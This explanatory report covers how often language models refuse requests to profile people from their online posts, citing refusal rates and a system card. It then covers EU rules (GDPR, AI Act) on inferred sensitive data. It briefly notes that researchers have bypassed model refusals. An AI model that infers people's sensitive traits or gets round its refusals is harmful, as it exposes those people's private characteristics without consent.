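In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that models seldom refused to profile Reddit users. Meta's models never refused, Anthropic's refused 2.8% of requests, and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments about topics such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter.

Developers' recent figures are harder to compare. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it had updated its multi-turn tests for tracking and surveillance. It rates the model's overall performance as comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and says the newer model tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier. This comparison doesn't show whether the models refuse most such requests or few of them.

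Tests by outside researchers often don't separate refusals from other outcomes. Lermen and colleagues' agent gave no name for 22 of the interviewed scientists, counting both refusals and cases where it found too little evidence. Researchers have also repeatedly bypassed models' refusals, so even a high refusal rate on plain requests would overstate the protection.

### Inferred data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which includes inferences. It bars organisations from processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this ban also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, such as the name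 of a person's partner, which can reveal their sexual orientation.

The prohibition in the stricter rules applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, as the court held in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. A company that wrongly infers that a customer is gay therefore needs the same justification as one that infers it correctly. Accuracy matters under other parts of the GDPR, which require organisations to keep personal data accurate and give people a right to have errors corrected.

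The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some inferences from biometric data regardless of their accuracy. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A classifier that guesses sexual orientation from faces would fall under the ban even if it did no better than chance. The ban has exceptions for some labelling of lawfully acquired data and some police work. It does not cover guesses about age or income, or a language model's guesses from someone's forum posts, which are not biometric data.
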